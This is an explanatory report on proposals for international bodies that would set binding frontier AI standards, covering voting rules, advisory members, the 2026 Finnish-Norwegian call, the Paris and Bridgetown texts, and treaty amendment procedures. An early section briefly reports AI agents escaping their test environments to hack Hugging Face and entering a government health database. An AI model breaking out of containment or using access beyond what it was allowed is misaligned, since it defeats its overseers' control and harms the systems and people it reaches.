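# International bodies that set binding frontier AI standards: votes, advisory members and compliance

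## What a binding frontier AI standard is, and which bodies exist today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and those being trained to surpass them. A binding standard for frontier AI would be a technical or safety requirement that states have a legal duty to carry out. As of early December 2026, no international body had the power to issue one. More than thirty governments have asked UN members to explore a standard-setting body, but the United States opposes global governance of AI. The UN's own AI forums can study and discuss AI but cannot impose obligations. Anyone who wants to build a body with more power than these forums has to decide who votes in it and how to treat states that must follow its rules without having voted on them.

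### The terms

For example, a simple rule might bar a developer from releasing a model above a stated level of capability until an outside evaluator has tested and passed it.

The rule fits in a sentence, but someone has to define the capability level (say, the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help), choose the test, decide what counts as passing, and settle who qualifies as an outside evaluator. A *standard* is the written requirement with all of these details included. Many standards are voluntary, such as the recommendations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, which governments can ignore without breaking any law. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a recommendation on how to benchmark foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Its backers call it the first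 international standard of its kind, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

A standard is *binding* when a state has a legal duty to carry it out. For the example rule, the state would probably have to pass a law, give some authority the power to hold back a release, and penalise developers who go ahead anyway. Companies are affected through national law. *Compliance* means conduct that matches the rule. A government can formally accept a rule and still not comply, for example by never hiring anyone to enforce it.

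International organisations use many names for their parts, but three recur. The *plenary* includes every member state. The *council* is smaller and takes most decisions between plenary meetings. The *technical body* consists of the experts or staff who draft standards and carry out inspections. In one plausible arrangement for the example rule, the technical body would write the test and propose the capability level, the council would adopt both, and the plenary would elect the council and approve the budget.

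A *voting member* is a state or organisation whose vote counts towards a decision. An *advisory member* may attend and speak but has no vote. It can be a state, a territory or a regional organisation such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Its official title may be observer, associate or consultative member, depending on the organisation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the body has 120 member states and a council of 20 of them adopts the example rule. All 120 have to apply it, although 100 had no vote on it. The rule also affects people in countries that never joined, because they will use the tested models too. The *representation gap* is the difference between those whom a decision binds or affects and those who had a vote on it. The gap is not automatically unfair, since the 100 may have helped to elect the 20. How much it matters for compliance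 is a harder, empirical question.

### Why states consider a common rule, and why many resist

Much of the case for a common rule comes from incidents in 2026. In July a swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of its test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. On the same day, at France's initiative, the UN Security Council held its first session specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a post by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recounts all three events.

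Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that individual countries cannot contain these risks. The heads of two leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also asked for common standards, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei came closest to the example rule, proposing global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, along with systems that would let states verify one another's commitments. Such a rule would appeal to a company that already tests carefully, because its rivals could no longer save time by skipping the test. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a similar problem among governments, a race to the bottom on safety standards, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety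 framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

The case also rests on geography. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital and emerging technologies, says that models may come from "a couple of geographies" while the risk can travel anywhere. He also cites a World Bank count of 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. A country with no frontier developer can write the example rule into its own law, but that law will mostly cover products sold at home and will do little about a training run on another continent or an agent that escapes from one.

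Resistance is strongest in the United States, which would have the most to regulate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days later President Donald Trump said that the United States was ahead of China by at least a year, would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to open up its work, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. One coherent worry behind this resistance is that a leading state would give some control over its lead to states that are behind, some of which would gain if it slowed down.

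Poorer states have a different concern, that they will miss out on AI's benefits. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That goal is compatible with a common safety test, though less so if only a few rich countries have the laboratories to run it.

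Some senior officials doubt that binding rules are feasible. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in July 2026 that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible". At the same event, Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the current political climate. He expected national frameworks and company policies to fill the gap, and other countries to import both along with the products. Stokel-Walker, who reported both remarks, noted that the UN does not claim to legislate on AI.

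### The two UN forums

The UN has set up two permanent forums for AI, neither of which can bind a state. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members and assesses evidence. In July 2026 it warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need to govern AI until it is too late to act. In September it published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack. A body that wrote binding standards would need work of this kind, but the panel only informs governments.

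The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart, open to every member state. It began in September 2025 and, after months of consultations on several continents, ended its first cycle with a two-day session in Geneva in July 2026. The two co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priorities, which is far short of voting on a rule. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the forum's main strength, the participation of all countries on formally equal terms, gives the process legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

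### The Finnish-Norwegian call and Singapore's suggestion

The most direct request for a new institution came on 21 September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, according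 to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Press counts of the signatories vary. The official page carried 22 names on the day of the launch. They represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, plus the European Commission:

- Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Moldova
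- Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Singapore
- Kenya and South Africa
- Australia and Canada

The launch list included no Latin American or Caribbean government and only two African ones. The United States, China, Britain and France were also missing, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. By 20 November the list had grown to 32 states and the Commission, by Gill's count.

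The call's signatories describe only one measure as mandatory, testing before deployment, and they address it to companies. They create no agency, name no threshold, and do not say who would vote in the institution or whether its standards would be binding. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described the call as one for binding international oversight, which the text does not demand.

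Singapore went a little further five days later. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the detailed obligations for later. Balakrishnan also suggested an institution that would do for AI some of what the ITU and the IAEA do in their fields. He thought rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies made it too late to call for a halt to development, which left shared rules as the remaining option. He compared these to traffic lights, which mean the same thing in New York and Beijing. He added that a durable arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without advanced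 models. As Garekar quotes the speech, the convention was an idea to explore, and Singapore did not table a draft treaty.

### The US-China channel

The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, have dealt with each other separately. After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for serious incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

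The White House said that the Dialogue would next meet by November. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, where the Asia-Pacific summit took place on 18 and 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks there would advance the Dialogue. He listed exchanging practices for testing advanced models before release among its aims, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. It is unclear whether a formal round then took place, and VOA's account of Shenzhen does not mention one. VOA reported one result from the talks, an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent described it on television afterwards, but neither government put it in a written statement.

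This channel shows that the United States will talk to China about AI incidents while rejecting global governance, so some cooperation is possible between the states that matter most to a future standards body. But the channel includes only those two countries, and neither government has said that it sets standards.

### Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November, France brought governments and developers together behind a joint text, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government calls a declaration. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to sharing information about incidents. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down their own models, including during training.

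The joint declaration is far from an international rule. Its signatories promise to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so each state stays in charge of its own. They agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The French and Dutch texts list verification among the urgent priorities, but the version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word.

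Published totals of signatories differ because the list kept growing. The Canadian page named six states. A day after the signing, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also named nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 23 November President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX reported. The US and Chinese governments had not signed at the launch, and neither had Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets. If governments acted on that, the voluntary declaration would carry a real penalty, but none of its commitments requires them to.

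Macron made these remarks in a video message to the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November. There Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Gill had ruled out a treaty three days earlier. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said, describing something that countries could use to build their own safety systems. The summit's closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, calls for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, it is a political appeal without firm funding, and there was no sign that Washington or Beijing had committed to it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall to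 his successor.

### Who has been in the room

Mottley complained in Bridgetown that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. The figure that people usually cite for this comes from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts, whose final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024. The advisory body looked at seven initiatives from outside the UN:

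- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration, from the second (2024)

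Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 took part in none of the seven. Seven states took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The count is more than two years old and predates every text from the autumn of 2026. It also measures whether countries were present, not whether they could vote. Only the Council of Europe's convention creates legal duties, and only for states that ratify it, so the 118 were absent mainly from discussions and declarations. Still, a founding group drawn from the usual participants would start with a wide representation gap. The Global Dialogue, which has no power to adopt a binding standard, has since brought in many of the absentees. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its Geneva session in July 2026 had never taken part in an AI debate before, Berliner Zeitung reported.

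## Bodies that have been proposed, and who would decide in them

The Finnish-Norwegian call proposes an institution but does not specify who would vote in it. Researchers have been more specific about what such a body would do. An older survey, *International AI Institutions*, collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models by function, such as building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions or distributing benefits. It listed whether to decide by consensus or simple majority among the open questions, many of which it left to future research.

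Researchers, not governments, proposed the five designs below, which vary widely in how fully they specify who would decide. Only one includes a complete voting rule for its council, which has two members.

### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) until someone knows how to build it safely. Their treaty is therefore much stricter than a rule requiring tests before release. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so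 developers could not legally repeat that training run.

The treaty would create an Executive Council and a technical body to adjust these limits, which are technical standards. The council would begin with the United States and China as its only members. It would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the Director-General, who would run the technical body. Every council member would have to agree to any positive decision, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions.

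If a new training method made training with 10²⁴ operations far more dangerous, the Director-General would propose a lower limit. If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could put the new limit into force at once, and every party would have to apply it unless the United States or China used its veto. The limit would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Other states would have very little say. The treaty has no plenary. The council may invite parties of its choice to join its debates and may show them sensitive information. Any party can recommend an amendment, which the council must consider but can reject. An amendment takes effect for all parties once the council members agree on it. All parties attend a review conference every three years, but the text gives the conference no decision-making power. Every state except two would therefore be an advisory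 member at best, and many would not take part in the council's debates. The parties are states, and the article on the treaty's organs gives regional organisations no role.

A party that disliked an amendment could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. States that never joined would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or attack facilities where someone was trying to build superintelligence. In exchange, states outside the council would not pay towards the regular budget, which only council members would fund.

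The representation gap could be especially wide for Taiwan. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so the treaty could hardly work without it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections without signing, much as it already does under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It would then have some of the heaviest duties in the agreement without being a party to it.

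The consensus rule would also apparently let either council member, the United States or China, block a finding against itself. The council decides whether a party has broken the treaty and whether inspectors may visit a suspected site, and the articles on these decisions do not exclude the accused state from voting. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each of the two watching the other with its own intelligence services, and on a requirement that the technical body pass everything it learns to both. Smaller states get no equivalent protection against a joint decision by the two.

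The case for this design is that the participation of the United States and China matters most, and that an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer parties must approve each change. The drafters expect the council to grow to include other states with significant power or leverage over AI, and they leave the choice to negotiation. Each new member would also have a veto, so growth would reduce the flexibility they want to protect. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. The channel that Washington and Beijing opened in September 2026 is far more limited than such a treaty.

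### Starting with willing states and using trade

A body can also begin with a group of willing states and use access to markets or chips to draw in the rest. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known plan of this type, an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave the licensing of companies to national regulators.

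Under this proposal, the organisation would write minimum standards for how states regulate their AI industries. Each state would turn these into national law and set up a regulator. The organisation would then certify the state if its law was adequate and its regulator could enforce it. Certified states would refuse to import products that have AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to sell chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. Under one illustrative standard, states would have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the same threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence.

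Trager and colleagues also suggest that a state should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, and each government would rather leave that to another. If the restrictions are already law everywhere, governments have to make an effort to avoid punishing. Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch and could unravel if one large market left.

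If the organisation adopted the example rule on testing before release, a developer in a certified state would deal with its own national regulator. International staff would enter its laboratory only if the state asked the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, a service the plan offers to countries that cannot afford their own regulator. This arrangement is meant partly to protect secrets, because states with weaker AI industries might use an international inspectorate to learn the leaders' methods. Under one option in the plan, a state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons for it. Board members from other countries might then have to vote on a rule they could not properly assess.

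The plan is much less definite about that board. Its members would include states with frontier developers, states without them, technical experts and civil society. The plan cites the IAEA, whose outgoing board identifies the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology and guarantees them seats. A similar rule for AI would let the board change as other countries caught up. The plan lists votes weighted by something like GDP, permanent seats and decision by consensus as ways to give powerful states extra influence, but does not choose among them. It does not specify the number of seats or the majority needed to adopt a standard. It also leaves open whether the organisation would be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership of governments and private bodies. The only definite regional element within the organisation is a quota system for staff, though the plan also mentions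 regional standards bodies as a place for stricter rules.

The standards might not be binding in the strict sense. Trager and colleagues note that certification does not need a treaty, because states would conform to trade. The legal duty would then come from each state's own law, which the state could repeal without breaking any international obligation. The difference might not matter much to a small country that sells software to Europe or the United States, because it would have to follow the rules, on which it may have had no vote, or lose its customers there.

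Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from an existing group. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes connects government bodies that test advanced models. Belfield lists ten countries as founders (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States), plus the European Union's AI Office. An International AI Agency would grow out of this network in five phases:

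1. The institutes test the newest models. Belfield scheduled this for 2025.
2. They share data, run joint tests and divide specialised work among themselves.
3. Governments agree on risk thresholds and safeguards at the international AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance, at first by comparing what companies have published with what they promised.
5. Auditors start trial inspections of data centres.

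In this design, a testing method becomes a standard without a council vote, once the institutes agree that it is the best way to test for a particular danger and each government writes it into its own rules. That suits a small group of like-minded regulators, but it provides no way to settle disagreements, and Belfield describes neither a council nor a voting rule for the agency. The EU's AI Office takes part in the network alongside institutes from three EU countries, and Belfield does not say whether these four would share one vote, have one each or have none.

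Belfield thinks including China would reduce the risk that states undercut one another on safety, but US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage make an agency of US allies more likely. The agency would get its power over other states from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Stockpiling would not help an excluded state for long, because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. Only a few exporters would have to cooperate, since the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

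A state without a seat would therefore have a strong reason to obey and a reason for resentment. Belfield concedes that critics could attack the agreement as they attack the NPT, for dividing the world into states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, might object to new limits. Belfield answers that American export controls already affect the whole market, and that the agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way to regain access.

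Belfield wrote the plan in September 2024, when an American institute belonged to the network and the US government had shown some interest in common testing. An agency led by the United States would now need support from a government that opposes global governance of AI.

### Giving everyone a seat

China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, offers a personal design for it, not its official charter. Huang wants a treaty organisation for civilian AI in which all member states have equal standing in the plenary, so that countries in the Global South gain leverage and the technological leaders cannot dominate.

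Standing committees of AI safety specialists would do the technical work. An advisory council would give an equal voice to affected communities, developers and governments, loosely following the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers sit alongside governments. States would first sign a framework convention and add protocols later. The rule on testing before release would probably need its own protocol, with the expert committee supplying the test. If these protocols worked like most others, each would bind only the states that accepted it.

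Huang mentions a "governing council" without saying who would sit on it. Two proposed subsidiary bodies, one for computing resources and one for evaluating frontier models, would have their own voting rules, but the design has none for the plenary or the council. Equal standing suggests one vote per state, but leaves open whether a standard would need a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity. The choice would matter greatly in an organisation that could have more than 190 members. The design does not mention regional organisations.

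Huang gives poorer states reasons to join besides the vote. Advanced members would pay into a fund for technology transfer, members would share a pool of computing power, and licences for some high-risk systems developed with public money would require technology sharing. This would partly meet Mottley's demand that every country should be able to build and test AI itself. However, the leading states would pay for most of it, and Huang does not explain what would persuade them to do so.

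Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would give states, companies, researchers and civil society equal representation. The European Union would launch the organisation, whose only task would be to prevent catastrophes. Bayer excludes privacy, bias and market regulation because governments disagree too much about them. A short charter would set out the basic principles, working groups would draft the detailed rules, and two emergency units could meet within hours of a warning.

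This design gives regions the clearest role. The EU or ASEAN could make second-layer agreements with more ambitious rules than the global ones, as long as the two sets of rules stayed technically compatible. Bayer does not say whether the EU or ASEAN would also have a vote on the global rules, which their members would have to follow.

The decision rule is incomplete. States could veto "foundational standards" but not technical enforcement, and companies could not define the categories of risk on their own. It is unclear whether each state would have its own veto, which would let a single government stop a foundational standard, or whether the states would hold one jointly. If they held it jointly, they would need a further rule for deciding when to use it. Equal representation also leaves the voting rule open, because four groups with equal numbers of seats could still decide by majority,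 by consensus or group by group.

Enforcement would fall mainly on companies. Most customers reach a powerful model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. Bayer would have the organisation license these connections and withdraw the licence of anyone who broke the rules. This would avoid having to ratify a treaty, but it would not place a legal duty on states, so it would not produce binding standards as defined here. It would also miss some of the most worrying cases. Bayer acknowledges that unregistered connections and private systems could escape control. A register of customer connections would probably not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which began inside OpenAI's own test environments.

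### The trade-off between deciding and binding

| Proposal | Members | Council | Who drafts | Vote that adopts | Whom it binds | Other states and regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | States | United States and China at first | Technical body | Consensus of the council | All parties | May advise if invited; no regional role |
| Trager and colleagues | States that join; legal form open | Frontier and other states, experts, civil society | The organisation, with regulators and firms | Not specified | Certified states, through their own laws | Lose trade if uncertified; regional staff quotas |
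| Belfield | Probably US allies | Not specified | Safety institutes and summits | Not specified | Members, through their own laws | Need compliance to import advanced chips; EU in the founding network |
| Völkerrechtsblog | States, by treaty | Composition not specified | Expert committees | Not specified | States that accept the treaty and its protocols | Every member sits in the plenary; regions not specified |
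| Bayer | States, companies, researchers, civil society | Equal representation; seats not specified | Working groups | State veto on foundational standards; otherwise not specified | Mainly companies, through licences | Regions may add stricter rules |

A small council can reach decisions, but few of the affected states will have agreed to them, and the others will comply only if someone can pressure them. A body with wide membership can bind many states with their consent, but it must first reconcile more interests. Huang acknowledges this difficulty, noting that the IAEA's statute took many years to conclude and that differences among members often produce deadlock.

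Size and speed are less closely related than this suggests. Two rivals that each hold a veto can block one another as thoroughly as 190 states can, while 52 governments negotiated the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization in about a month in 1944. Trager and colleagues cite that case to show that broad agreement can come quickly, but add that talks take much longer when groups of countries want different things. They also think the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear energy.

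Scher and colleagues would address the trade-off by keeping the voters few and recruiting all other states as parties without a vote. They expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all of these states, helped by offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctions on those that hold out. They also expect governments to join willingly once they understand that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The plan depends heavily on that last expectation, because a government that doubted the danger could easily see the treaty as a way for two countries to keep control of AI.

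Trager and colleagues grant that a club of aligned states could start faster and that its members would share secrets more readily. They think it would also lose legitimacy and that states outside it would comply less, though they don't measure how much less. They propose minimum standards for the whole world and stricter ones inside the club. A small group could begin while the broad talks continued, and the prospect of being left behind might help those talks progress.

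Belfield responds by urging patience. The IAEA began with limited safeguards and agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, yet 178 of the 193 UN members now belong to it. The parallel is imperfect because the Soviet Union was in the IAEA from the start, whereas Belfield expects an AI agency to begin without China, and because thirteen years is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

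Huang would add obligations through successive protocols, so that a large membership could begin with what it already agrees on. The difficult rules for frontier AI would probably come last, and if only some members accepted them, a small group would form again inside the large organisation. Bayer proposes a narrow mandate to limit disagreement, and would let the emergency units take urgent action without waiting for a general vote. That could speed up the response to an incident, but the states would still have to settle the foundational standards first.

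## How a standard comes to bind a state, and how it is updated

In most of the designs above, a council or plenary would adopt a standard by vote. That vote binds a state only if a treaty gives it that effect. Treaties do so in different ways, and an important difference is whether a state that does nothing after the vote has to apply the new standard.

### Ratifying every change

The traditional method is to amend the treaty itself. Governments agree on a new text at a meeting, and each then seeks approval at home, usually from its parliament. The amendment takes effect once enough states have ratified it, and it normally binds only those states, so a government can usually avoid the new duty by not ratifying.

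The three main treaties on hazardous chemicals and waste, the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, show how slow amending a treaty can be. Juliette Voinov Kohler, a legal adviser to their secretariat, writes in the Global Health Centre's *From Negotiation to Implementation* (2024) that three-quarters of the parties must consent before a change to the main text takes effect. This has happened only once, with a ban on exports of hazardous waste from richer to poorer countries that the parties to the Basel Convention adopted in 1995 and that took effect in 2019.

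A framework convention leaves the detailed duties to later protocols. Singapore suggested one for AI, and Huang included one in a design for a world AI organisation. Each protocol is a new treaty and binds only the states that ratify it. Klabbers and Morich (2024), in *Institutional Governance Mechanisms of Contemporary Regulatory Treaties*, trace the method to environmental law, where governments could typically agree only on broad principles and needed a forum to work out the rest.

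A protocol can follow its framework convention quickly or stall for years. Governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 and signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-damaging chemicals, thirty months later. The Basel Convention's protocol on liability dates from 1999 and needs 20 ratifications to take effect, but had 12 in 2024. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, WHO records, but left the rules on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them to an annex. They were still negotiating the annex sixteen months later, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026), and states cannot ratify the agreement until the annex is done.

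A framework convention on AI could therefore exist for years without any rule on testing before release.

### Letting silence count as consent

Under an opt-out procedure, a standard binds every member that does not object by a deadline. Civil aviation has worked this way since the Chicago Convention of 1944. Article 37 empowers the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to adopt standards, which it places in annexes to the convention. Under Article 90, an annex or amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of ICAO's council, on which only a minority of member states sit. The text then goes to all members and takes effect after three months, or longer if the council chooses, unless a majority of members register disapproval.

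A single state can still opt out of a standard without anyone's permission. Article 38 allows a government that finds a standard impracticable to notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. If the standard is an amendment, it must do so within sixty days. In March 2022 the council adopted several new standards, including a common format for electronic pilot licences, and most of them applied from 3 November, about eight months later (ICAO, 2022).

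The main treaty on safety at sea makes collective objection easier. States adopt technical amendments in a committee of the International Maritime Organization. These count as accepted after a fixed period of one to two years unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. Accepted amendments take effect six months later, except for the states that objected. An AI treaty could copy the tonnage test by counting computing capacity, which would give the United States and China considerable power to block amendments even if they held few votes.

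Voinov Kohler writes that the chemicals treaties use ratification for the main text because it contains the rights and obligations, and opt-outs for most annexes because they are mainly technical and procedural. This distinction would be hard to draw for frontier AI. In the example rule on testing before release, changing the capability level that triggers the test could bring a dozen more companies under the rule, even though the level looks like a technical detail.

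States can also opt out of the default in advance. When a government joins the Stockholm Convention, it may declare that newly listed chemicals will bind it only after it ratifies each listing. An AI treaty with the same clause might attract cautious governments, but updates would take longer to bind them.

### How the 2024 health amendments fared

The International Health Regulations, which oblige states to detect and report outbreaks, are the best recent test of an opt-out procedure. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's plenary, adopts an amendment and the Director-General notifies every state. A state may then reject the amendment or enter a reservation, which excludes a stated part of the text. If it does neither, the amendment becomes binding on a fixed date, as explained by the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries.

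In January 2022 the United States proposed broad changes to the Regulations in response to COVID-19. That May, governments could agree only on a procedural part, which shortened the wait before future amendments take effect, from 24 months to 12, and the time for rejecting them, from 18 months to 10. This change followed the old timetable and took effect on 31 May 2024. The next day the Assembly adopted the substantive amendments by consensus, after negotiators had worked through more than 300 proposals. The amendments introduced a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help states carry out the Regulations.

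The twelve months began only when the Director-General sent the formal notice on 19 September 2024. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, which took effect two months later. Eleven states rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States.

Seven of the eleven rejected the amendments for a procedural reason: their parliaments had to approve new international obligations first. They intended to withdraw the rejection afterwards. Germany's constitution requires ratifying legislation for the amendments, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*, and the lower house has since passed it. The shorter deadline probably made this problem worse. It sped up the international process but left parliaments less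 time, and some could not finish before the deadline.

The United States objected to the amendments on political grounds. In a joint statement published by the US health department on 18 July 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the amendments expanded the WHO's authority, lacked adequate public input, used vague terms and risked "unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy". The German ministry says that the amendments leave Germany's sovereignty and its own health measures untouched. The text supports the German reading at least on enforcement, because the new committee may only advise and assist.

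Kennedy and Rubio also noted that the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO. The Regulations do allow this, because a country outside the WHO can be a party to them, although it has no vote in the Assembly that amends them. Such a country can still reject an amendment by the deadline or leave the Regulations with six months' notice.

The great majority of the nearly 200 parties accepted the amendments, though their silence doesn't show that they all examined them. The eleven that rejected them included some of the world's largest economies, so whether the procedure worked depends on whether one counts states or considers the size of their economies. An AI standard with the same result would not bind the United States, where several leading developers are based, or the Netherlands, a key supplier of equipment for making advanced chips. The opt-out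 from a frontier AI standard is most useful to the few states whose companies the standard is meant to restrain.

### Binding states that vote against

The Montreal Protocol contains a stronger rule, under which a state can vote against a standard and still have to apply it. Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) covers "adjustments", mostly tighter limits on chemicals that the protocol already controls. The procedure has four steps:

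1. Experts assess the science, the technology and the costs.
2. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the parties meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every party, normally six months after the UN formally notifies them of it.

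The original text required two-thirds of the votes, from countries that together accounted for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An amendment text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, later replaced this test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. The heaviest users thus lost the blocking power their consumption had given them, and developing countries as a group gained one.

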